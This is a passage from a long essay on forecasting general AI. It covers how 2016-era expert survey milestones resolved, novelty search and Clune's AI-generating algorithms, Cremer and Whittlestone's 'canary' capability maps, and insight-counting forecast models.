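| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2059 | 2026, with a caveat | Yes, last of those reached |

The program Pluribus beat top professionals at Texas hold 'em, but it did not enter the World Series of Poker. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European StarCraft server but did not beat the very best. Nobody ran the exact tests for translation and essays, as Zhang and colleagues complained, so those dates are judgements based on when models of GPT-4's generation appeared. The Python date is that of OpenAI's Codex, a model trained to write code.

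Grace and colleagues asked about a Go machine that learns from as few games as a person because AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before their survey opened. This milestone is a better test of how efficiently a machine learns than a win is. They put Lee's lifetime total at about 50,000 games and AlphaGo's at about 100 million. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, surpassed AlphaGo after 4.9 million games, still about 100 times as many as Lee had played.

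The song milestone is hard to score because the question was whether AI could write a song good enough for the Top 40. In November 2025 an AI-generated track led Billboard's country download chart, which takes far fewer sales than the Top 40. The evidence for the running milestone is a half-marathon in Beijing, where a humanoid robot built by the phone maker Honor finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. Nobody staged the survey's 5 km race through city streets against human runners, but the robot would have won it at its average half-marathon pace.

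For the first few years, the respondents looked slightly too hopeful. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 forecasts implied about four resolved milestones by the start of 2022, with a plausible range of one to seven, and they counted two. The milestone with the earliest forecast date, 2019, was beating the best people at new levels of the video game Angry Birds, and it was still unmet. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether it was too hard or whether no large laboratory had made the effort. Since then, the forecast dates have mostly been too late. Eight of the twelve milestones in the table arrived ahead of their dates, and only laundry is clearly late.

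Experts predicted the order of the milestones better than the dates, at least among the milestones reached so far. For the eight reached in full or in effect, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order is about 0.85, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. This overstates the agreement because it leaves out milestones that haven't been reached. Adding laundry and the restricted version of Go in last place lowers the figure to about 0.48, and adding Angry Birds would probably lower it further. Most of the mismatch comes from mathematics, which arrived decades earlier than predicted, and from manual work, which did not.

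### Mathematics arrived early

Respondents to a 2016 survey expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, but it took about nine. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the top human score was 90.

Experts had begun to revise this forecast by 2019, when Zhang and colleagues found that the predicted date for the Putnam was 29.3 years earlier than in 2016 and the date for publishable theorems was 11.9 years earlier. Both dates moved earlier even though the 2019 question was stricter, since it required public achievement, not just feasibility. Respondents in 2023 were still cautious about research mathematics. They expected publishable theorems in 2045 and the solution of a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 2050.

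In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list and had been open since 1859. The survey requires a machine to solve the problem "without more input from humans", so an assisted proof may not qualify. The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Even on a strict reading, the 2023 median for publishable theorems was far too late. One part of the 2016 milestone is harder to judge, because it also required the machine to come up with the theorems, and people had posed both problems long ago.

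Professional forecasters did no better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record on short-range questions) and 80 subject experts made forecasts and debated them. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

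A single event cannot show that 2.3% was a bad forecast, since unlikely things happen. But the tournament also included questions about three AI benchmarks, and forecasters appear to have underestimated progress on those too. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils, superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to progress as great as occurred by mid-2025, and domain experts had given 21.4%. The experts' forecast was less wrong, which suggests that knowing the field helped and that general forecasting skill did not make up for lacking that knowledge.

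In 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to wire a new house from a one-sentence instruction within 17 years, five years before they could prove publishable theorems and ten years before they could solve a famous open problem, but the mathematics came first. Moravec's paradox would have led a forecaster to the better order. It does not cover every physical task, however, because the robot runner arrived about two years ahead of its forecast. Running on a road repeats one movement thousands of times, while folding shirts or pulling cable through walls involves soft or hidden materials that behave a little differently each time. Machines also get far less practice at these tasks than at mathematics, where a computer can check many answers automatically.

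### Milestones and general AI moved separately

Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between an expert's date for human-level AI and that expert's dates for the milestones. If experts had treated the milestones as steps towards general AI, those who expected the milestones early should also have expected human-level AI early.

The averages show the same pattern over time. Between 2016 and 2019, the dates for 13 of 18 milestones moved earlier, some by decades, while the date for human-level AI stayed at about 2060. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved by an average of only one year, and eleven of them moved later. The change in researchers' views about general AI in the year of ChatGPT therefore did not come from a matching change in their views of the listed steps.

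One explanation is that the respondents did not think the milestones mattered much for HLMI, although all of them are prerequisites by definition. HLMI means that machines can do every task, so the slowest task sets the date, and success in mathematics brings HLMI nearer only if mathematics was the bottleneck. The 2016 forecasts made it look like one, because they dated theorem proving, the last milestone, just two years before HLMI. With that obstacle largely gone, the remaining tasks involve hands or open-ended judgement, and they could still take a long time.

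The more likely explanation is that respondents answered quickly. The 2016 survey took about 12 minutes, and they answered one question at a time without having to make their answers consistent. In the version that asked for years, the median respondent expected HLMI in 40 years and the automation of AI research in 50, even though a machine that can do every task can also do AI research. Answers like these are weak evidence about which steps depend on others.

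### How soft the dates are

The answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents asked for the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Every survey in the series showed this pattern. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they average the two. Asking about "every occupation" instead of "every task" makes an even larger difference. AI Impacts reports that in 2016 respondents gave HLMI, the "every task" question, a median 10% chance within 20 years, but gave the automation of all occupations only 0.01%.

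The forecast dates also depend on how analysts combine the experts' answers. From the 2016 answers, Grace and colleagues calculated 2025 for the Atari milestone. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to each person's answers but combined the people by taking medians of the curves' parameters, and got late 2033 from the same data, about nine years later. Both dates were too late, since Agent57, the DeepMind system that met the milestone, appeared in March 2020.

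Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that a gamma curve, which has two adjustable parameters, often cannot pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance of the event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Errors like this nearly cancelled out in the totals, and the method of combining people's answers mattered more. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, answers clustered near 0% and near 100%, so an average near the middle describes almost nobody. Adamczewski pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, took the median and arrived at a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of the experts in effect gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. Adamczewski recommends against reducing the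 survey to a single year.

Only 15% to 21% of the people contacted for the larger surveys replied, but this is a less serious problem than it looks. In 2016 those who replied had fewer citations and less experience than those who did not, but neither citations nor seniority predicted the HLMI date, so a fuller sample of senior people would probably have given much the same result. Where respondents had studied mattered far more. In 2016 those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. By 2023 Asian respondents expected it only 11 years earlier than the rest. Selection is a clearer problem in the AGI-09 sample, since people who attend a conference on building general AI are likely to think it can be built soon.

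Many milestones are also vague. It is hard to say when a machine can provide telephone banking "without annoying customers more than humans", or when an essay would get high marks from an unspecified teacher. The 2016 wording, which asked about feasibility, adds to the difficulty because no one can observe what a laboratory could have done within a year had it tried. Zhang and colleagues fixed that by asking about public achievement instead, but an easy task may still go undone because nobody wants the result.

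Sarma and colleagues, writing early in 2026, still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, and they listed the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The 2016 milestones now partly fill that gap, although nobody knows how well accuracy about poker or essays predicts accuracy about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's smaller expert panel is newer. Its median date, which covers only non-physical work, is 2050, three years later than the 2023 survey's date for all tasks, including physical ones. This may be partly because the panel had to imagine a product on sale at a reasonable price, while survey respondents had to imagine only something a laboratory could build.

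None of the large surveys included a question on whether existing methods would be enough for general AI, though a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked researchers this in 2025. The surveys also had no question about which milestones must come before others. Carla Zoe Cremer came closer to this by interviewing researchers about what deep learning could not do.

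## 2011 to 2021: attempts to say in advance which abilities must come first

Between 2011 and 2021, a few researchers asked whether anyone can say which abilities would have to come first on the way to general AI. Some proposed maps of those abilities, while others argued that nobody can draw one. The best-known evidence against such maps came from simulated robots in a maze.

### A search that ignores its goal

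An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Usually it ranks the candidates with a fitness function, a score for how close each one comes to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that such a score can lead a search away from its goal. They used the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first push your fingers further in, so a score for how nearly free they are would fall after the right first move. Lehman and Stanley call a goal like this deceptive.

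Their alternative, novelty search, drops the fitness function and favours whatever the search has not seen before. It works as follows:

1. Run each candidate and record its behaviour. In the maze, the behaviour is just the place where the robot is when its time runs out.
2. Compare this behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared.
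3. Compute a novelty score, the average distance to the k most similar behaviours: ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].
4. If the score is above a threshold, add the candidate to the archive.
5. Let the candidates with the highest scores reproduce, and start again.

The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only so that it knows when to stop.

Suppose k is 3 and distance is the squared distance between finishing points, as in the maze experiments. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end might have squared distances of 1, 4 and 4 to its nearest neighbours, which average to a novelty score of 3. A robot that stops in a corridor no earlier robot has reached might have distances of 100, 100 and 400, for a score of 200. The robot in the corridor is much more likely to have descendants, even if it finished further from the goal.

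A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to the walls and four that worked as a compass towards the goal. Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with direct pursuit, which ranked robots by how near the goal they finished, and with a control that picked parents at random. All three used the evolutionary algorithm NEAT, with the same settings and up to 250,000 trials per run. The hard maze had dead ends that ran close to the goal, so a successful line of robots had to pass through versions that finished much further away.

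| Maze | Novelty search | Direct pursuit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

On the medium maze novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and direct pursuit about 56,000. On the hard maze, direct pursuit was no better than choosing parents at random. (A later passage of the paper gives it four successes instead of three, which changes nothing.)

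Novelty search also solved the hard maze with other descriptions of behaviour. It succeeded when the program recorded 200 points along each robot's path instead of only the last one. It also succeeded when the program could distinguish only 16 regions of the maze, though it took about three times as long. But when the program described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. With that description, a robot in a dead end and a robot on the right path look identical if they are equally far from the goal, which hides steps needed to solve the maze.

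Lehman and Stanley then tried a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, robots produced by novelty search averaged 4.0 metres, against 2.9 for direct pursuit. The best robot from novelty search went 13.7 metres, and the best from direct pursuit went 6.8. Direct pursuit tended to favour robots that fell a long way forward. Novelty search soon ran out of new ways to fall, so robots then had to stay upright to do anything new.

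### Why the steps might be unpredictable

Stanley drew a wider lesson from Picbreeder, a website where more than 1,000 people bred nearly 10,000 images by choosing which ones should have offspring. In his slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, he describes breeding a picture of a car from an alien face that another user had bred. He had hoped for more alien faces, but over the generations the eyes moved down and turned into wheels. If he had been looking for a car, he would not have chosen the alien face. He reports that most of the site's best images have a similar history. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) set the site's own images as targets for the evolutionary algorithm and could not reproduce them. They concluded that the algorithm was not to blame, since it had produced the same images when people chose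 freely.

Stanley and Lehman's book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) extends this to human invention. Its examples, according to FoAM's reading notes, include vacuum tubes, which the first computers needed but nobody had developed for computing, and radar equipment, which led to microwave ovens. Stanley and Lehman suggest that almost no prerequisite of a major invention was invented with that invention in mind. They also write, in a passage that the blogger kingcnut quotes in *Review Essay*, that the stepping stones to intelligence "do not resemble intelligence at all". One of their examples is a flatworm-like ancestor whose great contribution was a body with matching left and right sides.

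If this is right, the lists of milestones in expert surveys are of little use for working out which abilities lead to which others, since researchers chose most items because they look like parts of human intelligence. Dreyfus had said something similar about chess in 1965, but he argued from how chess programs worked. Lehman and Stanley argue more generally in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a measure of closeness to it helps in finding a way to reach it.

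They accept that setting a goal and pursuing it still makes sense when the goal is only one step away. So their argument applies to AGI only if several unknown steps remain, and people who think existing methods are enough deny that.

### Clune's two routes

Clune (2019), then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, used similar reasoning in *AI-GAs* to recommend a different way of doing AI research. He thought most of the field was following what he called the manual path, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and someone eventually combines them. He listed dozens of candidate blocks, including attention mechanisms, planning, causal reasoning and ways for a network to learn new things without overwriting old ones. He asked how many more were undiscovered and who would put them together. The blocks interact, so a version that works well with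 some might fail with others. The most ambitious combinations at the time had used about six to thirteen blocks. Clune thought the final assembly might take an effort like the Apollo program.

The other route is an AI-generating algorithm, which would search for the building blocks itself. Clune thought it needed three parts:

- a search for good network designs;
- a search for good learning methods, known as meta-learning;
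- a way to generate the tasks and surroundings in which the systems learn, which he considered the hardest part and the least studied.

Clune argued mainly from history. Computer-vision researchers first wrote programs by hand, then designed visual features by hand and let a machine learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let neural networks learn everything, which worked better. Clune expected the design of learning systems to become learned in the same way. He also pointed out that evolution, a very simple process, had already produced general intelligence once, though with an enormous amount of computation. He thought automating the design of learning systems was more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, but he was highly uncertain, and he expected the manual path to produce more useful systems in the meantime.

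The leading systems of 2026 fit neither description exactly. People designed their basic architecture, the transformer, and combined it with a few other blocks from Clune's list, such as skip connections and normalisation. Nearly everything else came from training on data. Clune was right that learned components would replace designed ones, but researchers did not build these systems by letting an algorithm search freely for the parts of a mind. The systems also needed far fewer separate pieces than he feared.

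### How far the mazes carry over

Lehman and Stanley built mazes with misleading dead ends, so their experiments show that pursuing a deceptive goal directly can fail, but not how often real goals are deceptive. They also warned readers not to conclude that novelty search is the better method in general.

The version with missing walls is a better model of AI research, because anyone can write endless new programs that do nothing useful. In that version, robots could always reach somewhere new by wandering further into the empty space outside the maze, and novelty search lost nearly all its advantage. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, report that in large spaces novelty search can spend most of its effort on regions that lead nowhere, and that adding back a measure of success can help it find useful stepping stones.

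Scientists also do better than random variation. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) cites Picbreeder as a sign that people are unusually good at recognising a promising step even when they don't know where it leads. This ability would let a researcher see that a new method matters, but not list the methods that AGI will need.

Language models are the hardest case for Stanley and Lehman's argument. Companies train them mainly to reduce a single number, the error in predicting the next piece of text, and pursuing that objective on an enormous scale produced translation, programming and arithmetic. Dead ends like those that trapped the maze robots seem to be less of a problem when training adjusts billions of numbers at once. Stanley and Lehman could fairly reply that predicting text does not look much like doing arithmetic, so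 the ability arrived as a by-product, and that the Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 were working on machine translation. But an AI company in 2020 could make progress by sticking with text prediction and noticing that it was producing more than expected.

Even if the argument is correct, it does not imply a date for general AI. If nobody can name the remaining steps, nobody can know whether there are one or thirty. A forecaster who accepts the argument has little basis for a forecast except an outside view like Davidson's.

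### What 25 experts thought was missing

In 2019 and early 2020, while at the University of Oxford, Cremer interviewed 25 experts for 30 to 60 minutes each. A little over half worked in machine learning or computer science, and the others were psychologists, philosophers, mathematicians, neuroscientists and an engineer. She asked them about the limits of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks behind nearly all of today's AI. Her questions included what deep learning would never be able to do, and why machines could not yet write the discussion section of a scientific paper. She did not ask them to predict dates, since few experts are trained in forecasting.

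The experts named 40 limitations. Some were fairly specific, such as handling grammar or answering questions about a picture, and others were broad, such as common sense or conscious perception. Cremer kept each expert's own terms, so several items probably describe the same problem.

Optimists and pessimists mostly agreed that the limitations existed but disagreed about what they meant. When a network handled grammar badly, pessimists took it as a sign of a missing insight. Optimists thought that deep learning would get there with more data and computing, or that intelligence didn't require the skill in the first place. Some optimists found it plausible that researchers had already made all the fundamental discoveries. Pessimists often drew on what they knew of animal minds, and thought that enlarging networks was either infeasible or too wasteful. Cremer traced the disagreement to five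 open questions:

- Abstraction: do neural networks form abstract concepts effectively?
- Generalisation: is their success on new examples a reason for optimism?
- Explanatory models: does general intelligence need compact models of cause and effect, and can deep learning build them?
- Planning: will long-term planning emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
- Intervention: must a system learn by acting in a complex real environment?

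Some of the remarks can now be checked. One optimist expected attention mechanisms and training on public GitHub code to lead by small steps to superintelligence. Such training has since produced systems able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day, but not superintelligence. One pessimist thought deep learning worked well only for tidy problems with plenty of labelled data, but language models have since learned most of what they can do from unlabelled text. The pessimists' complaint that networks need far more data than people do has held up better.

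Cremer chose the sample for variety, not to represent the field, so the interviews show which arguments experts had but not how common each view was.

### Drawing the map

Cremer and Whittlestone (2020), in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, used the interviews to look for milestones that many later ones depend on. They called these canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air, because reaching one would be an early warning of rapid progress elsewhere. Their method has three steps:

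1. Ask experts about the limits of current methods, and restate each limit as a milestone.
2. Draw arrows between milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely.
3. Pick the milestones with the most outgoing arrows.

Cremer and Whittlestone recommended a fuzzy cognitive map for the second step. Each milestone has a value between 0 and 1 showing how far it is present, and each arrow between milestones can have a weight, so a computer can calculate how a change in one milestone affects the others. Cremer and Whittlestone left out the weights in their own trial.

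The trial concerned progress towards HLMI, which the researchers defined less strictly than the surveys did, as matching an average adult on the mental skills needed for economically relevant tasks. They turned the interview answers into 34 milestones and found two canaries.

Symbol-like representations are abstract, discrete and separable descriptions of what a system takes in. They allow variable binding, or attaching a value to a placeholder, as when a person reads "x = 7" and later uses that value for x. Cremer and Whittlestone thought grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory depended on this ability.

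Flexible memory is the ability to store knowledge, find it again, and change it when new information comes in. They gave a reason for each arrow leading out of flexible memory. A system that reinterprets old information has to retrieve and alter it. A system that learns from a changing stream of data has to keep modifying what it has stored. Long delays between action and reward require a record of past actions, and drawing an analogy requires recalling earlier cases.

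A year later Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, added a third canary, the ability to reason about things that are not visible, such as numbers or intentions. They also widened the definition of a canary to include bottlenecks, which are milestones that must be reached before something important can be achieved.

In both papers they caution that they drew the arrows themselves. The method calls for groups of experts from different fields to argue about the map and vote if necessary, but that did not happen. So although the milestones reflect the views of 25 experts, the choice of canaries reflects those of two people. The number of arrows also depends on how finely the list is divided. Continual learning and learning from a changing stream of data are nearly the same, yet each has its own arrow from flexible memory. Merging them would cut the five arrows in the published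 extract of the map to four.

The same idea had appeared in Ross Gruetzemacher's 2019 paper *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*. Gruetzemacher thought that dating milestones one at a time ignored what experts know about how the milestones relate. He proposed combining maps of this kind with the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the others' answers between rounds. This would produce a single map with a probability distribution for the date of each development, which a forecaster would need to tell steps in series from steps in parallel. Gruetzemacher did not produce the map.

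### When a complete map would exist

Levin and Maas's *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) asked when researchers would know the remaining steps to general AI well enough for a government to complete them by funding the work. They called this stage the runway. They compared it to the Manhattan Project, which began after physicists had divided the atomic bomb into definite problems, such as enriching uranium. Levin and Maas argued that the United States could have spent 40% of its national income on military nuclear physics in 1932 and still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend it on.

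They described this in terms of a problem's surface area, meaning how many people can usefully work on it at once. A problem has a small surface area if it needs a sequence of insights, each depending on the last, and a large one if it breaks into parts that separate teams can solve. In other words, money helps most when the remaining steps are in parallel. They outlined three scenarios:

- Approaching the runway: AGI still needs basic discoveries, after which a large engineering project could complete it.
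- Already on the runway: the discoveries exist, and enlarging systems like the language model GPT-3 would be enough, whether the last one turned out to be GPT-5 or GPT-12.
- No runway: one final insight, nearly free to apply, suddenly turns existing systems into AGI, and no clear plan ever appears beforehand.

Levin and Maas thought the first scenario most likely, because almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full plan for AGI, none had secured even a few billion dollars a year, and no government seemed to have started a secret crash programme. They thought the third scenario would be surprising, because all comparable projects, including the Apollo program and the Human Genome Project, had succeeded through large-scale engineering. That is weak evidence, since a list of megaprojects leaves out anything achieved without one. Stanley and Lehman's examples have the opposite bias, because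 they collected inventions with accidental origins.

They also proposed signs that the runway was near: a clear list of sub-problems, a known relation between resources and results, progress that depends more on equipment than on rare talent, several approaches that can be tried at once, quick feedback from experiments, and changes in how laboratories and governments behave.

Several of these signs have since appeared. Levin and Maas put a Manhattan-scale effort at about $80 billion a year and thought it effectively beyond private companies, which now spend several times that on AI. By their reasoning, this suggests that the companies have found ways to use the money. It does not show that they know every remaining step, because a company may build data centres to sell what today's models can do. Levin and Maas also noted that an American military research agency had misjudged its position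 before, spending about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 on a programme aimed at what we would now call AGI, long before anyone knew how to build it. GPT-5, released in 2025, fell well short of AGI on most definitions, so if the second scenario is correct, reaching AGI will take a later GPT model.

### Checking the arrows

Cremer and Whittlestone wrote that the only way to learn how accurate their method is would be to try it and track its predictions. The table lists the abilities they described as depending on one of the two original canaries, except for two that are hard to separate from the rest.

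| Ability | Canary expected to come first | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Symbol-like representations | Reached by about 2020 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Symbol-like representations | Reached by 2025 |
| Concept formation | Symbol-like representations | Too vague to score |
| Reinterpreting earlier information | Flexible memory | Reached within a conversation |
| Learning how to learn | Flexible memory | Partly, from examples in the prompt |
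| Analogical reasoning | Flexible memory | Reached on many tests, but fragile |
| Continual learning | Flexible memory | Not reached |

In May 2020, only months after Cremer's last interviews, OpenAI published GPT-3, which wrote fluent and grammatical English. Reading comprehension, another of the 34 milestones, followed soon after. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored better than about 93% of test-takers on the reading and writing part of the SAT, an American college admissions test. AI systems achieved gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. No laboratory first built symbol-like representations as a separate advance in any of these cases. The companies trained transformers on more text and later gave them practice on problems with checkable answers.

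Flexible memory has done better as a canary. Continual learning, the ability that most clearly needs lasting storage, is the one that has lagged, and researchers still name it among the main gaps. Systems can reinterpret information and pick up new tasks while the material is in their input, but this requires much less than the memory Cremer and Whittlestone had in mind. The evidence on analogy is mixed. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of their analogy problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then changed the problems, for example by shuffling the alphabet in letter puzzles, and found that people still did well but the GPT models did much worse.

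Whether any of this refutes the map depends on what its arrows mean. If an arrow from A to B means only that progress on A makes progress on B more likely, grammar could arrive first without contradicting the map, but a forecaster could not learn much from the arrow. If it means that A is a prerequisite for B, the map makes a definite prediction, and testing it requires finding out whether language models acquired symbol-like representations on their own.

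### Symbols inside language models

A defender of the map can argue that the abilities did rest on symbol-like representations, but that training produced these along the way, so nobody had to invent them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have found evidence for this.

In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how language models keep track of which facts belong to which people. A model told that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, for example, has to avoid mixing them up. Feng and Steinhardt found that models mark a name and its matching fact with related patterns of activity, which they called binding IDs. By editing these patterns, they could make a model answer as if the two people had swapped homes. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model from the two families they tested.

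Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière (2025) studied how variable binding develops in a small transformer with no built-in component for handling variables. They trained it on short programs in which one variable takes its value from another, as in a = 3, b = a, c = b, to output the value of the last variable. At first its answers were random numbers. Then it relied on a shortcut that favoured the early lines of the program. Finally it developed a mechanism that followed the chain from variable to variable.

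Yukang Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for something closer to symbols in a large language model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They gave it invented words arranged by a rule, such as "the third is the same as the first". Parts of the network in the early layers turned each word into a marker for its role in the pattern. Parts in the middle layers predicted the next role, and parts in the later layers looked up the word that filled it. Applying a rule to roles regardless of the words that fill them is much of what people mean by using symbols.

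The match with the canary is still incomplete. Cremer and Whittlestone asked for discrete representations, but Feng and Steinhardt found that binding IDs vary continuously and that a model confuses those that are close together. Models can also do arithmetic in ways textbooks don't teach. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one pathway that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that works out its last digit. These studies also use short, artificial tasks, so they show that the mechanisms exist but not that fluent grammar or a long proof depends on them.

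If the defence succeeds, it preserves the claim that one ability depends on the other, but the earlier ability still fails as a warning sign. A warning sign has to be visible before the thing it warns of, and researchers found binding IDs by looking inside models that could already write, read and reason to some degree. The underlying problem is that experts in 2020 could not tell whether an item on the interview list was a capability that larger networks would acquire in training or a discovery that somebody still had to make. A forecaster who had counted symbol-like representations as a separate discovery, and allowed several years for it, would have added time for something that ordinary training supplied.

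## 2018 to 2023: forecasts that count or multiply the missing steps

Forecasters can try to count the steps to AGI, or estimate how likely each one is, even without a reliable list of them. Several people did so between 2018 and 2023, and their estimates of the chance of AGI ranged from 0.4% by 2043 to about 11% by 2050.

### Russell's list

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, named the steps he thought were missing but did not date them. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, an interview about his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he said human-level AI was several breakthroughs away. He listed four kinds of system that researchers still needed to build:

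- Language: systems that really understand human language, instead of understanding it superficially.
- Managing their own thinking: systems that direct their own computation towards whatever is useful for the task.
- Cumulative learning: systems that build up concepts and theories and use them to learn from new information, instead of always starting from scratch.
- Long-range planning: systems that reason and plan over long time scales.

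These are capabilities, but Russell assumed that each would require a new idea. He thought planning was the most important. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work involves tens of millions of tiny decisions about moving muscles. Nobody plans at that level. A person plans to "drive to work", fills in the route later, and makes steering corrections only when they are needed. Russell thought that people operate at dozens of such levels of abstraction and that machines mostly could not create them.

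AI agents can now often finish day-long software tasks, which require some long-range planning. Some systems also manage their own thinking in a limited way, by spending more computation on harder questions. Cumulative learning has lagged, as has continual learning, which appears on Cremer and Whittlestone's map. Whether language models understand language depends on what one means by understanding, so that item is hard to score.

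Russell also warned that a breakthrough can come overnight. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared that extracting energy from atoms was impossible. The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. The example gives good reason to distrust confident claims that a discovery is far off, but Szilard's idea alone did not produce atomic energy. He still needed an element that would sustain the reaction, and his experiments with beryllium and indium failed. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for uranium fission in December 1938, a discovery Szilard could not have planned for, and Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942, nine years after Szilard's idea.

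Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, called the missing breakthroughs "inherently unpredictable". He quoted McCarthy's remark about 1.7 Einsteins and five to 500 years, which he said was still true. He thought it overly optimistic to expect more data or computing power to be enough, since language systems had already processed thousands of times more text than any person had read and still understood it poorly. He expected researchers to move back within a decade towards systems composed of separate modules built on logic and probability, with deep learning mainly connecting them to raw data. He admitted that few shared this view. Four years later the leading systems are still large neural networks that learn almost everything from data, although they use conventional software such as code interpreters and proof checkers.

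### Counting discoveries

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to put numbers on the kind of progress Russell thought unpredictable. Its researchers assumed that AI advances through insights, meaning ideas that let people do more with the same resources. They then built a forecast as follows:

1. List the major insights in the history of AI, with dates. The threshold was roughly the importance of long short-term memory (LSTM), a 1997 network design that helps a system remember information over long sequences.
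2. Fit a straight line to the running total since 1945, which gives a steady number of new insights a year.
3. Choose a probability distribution for the total number that AGI needs. Users of the interactive version could enter their own guess about the share already found, or use a Pareto distribution.
4. Calculate the chance that the running total will have reached the required total by each future year.

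A Pareto distribution suits quantities that might be many times larger than their smallest plausible value, such as personal fortunes. If N is the number of insights AGI needs and m is the smallest value N could have, the chance that N exceeds x is (m/x)ᵃ. The smaller the number a, called the tail index, the more slowly that chance falls as x grows, so a small a leaves a lot of probability on very large totals.

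Suppose researchers have found n insights and AGI does not exist. If AGI arrives as soon as researchers find the last insight, N must be greater than n. To find the chance that N exceeds x given that it exceeds n, divide one probability by the other:

(m/x)ᵃ ÷ (m/n)ᵃ = (n/x)ᵃ

The unknown minimum m cancels. If researchers find r new insights a year, they will have n + rt of them after t years. AGI will still be missing if N is greater than that, so the chance that they will have finished is:

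1 − (n/(n + rt))ᵃ

For example, if n = 100, r = 1.5 and a = 0.5, there will be 145 insights after 30 years. The square root of 100/145 is about 0.83, so the chance of AGI within 30 years is about 17%. The median is 200 years, because 300 more insights will by then have reduced 100/(100 + 1.5t) to a quarter, whose square root is a half.

The table keeps n and r the same and changes only the tail index.

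| Tail index a | Chance AGI needs over ten times the insights found so far | Chance of AGI within 30 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 31% | 67 years |
| 0.5 | 32% | 17% | 200 years |
| 0.2 | 63% | 7% | about 2,070 years |

Epoch AI summarised the Median Group's forecast as a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median beyond the year 3000. Those figures look closest to the bottom row. Starting from 2018, a tail index of 0.2 with the illustrative values for n and r gives about 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. But an index that low also implies a 40% chance that AGI needs over a hundred times as many insights as researchers have found since 1945. We can't judge from the list of past discoveries whether that is reasonable, so the median beyond 3000 comes mostly from the choice of distribution.

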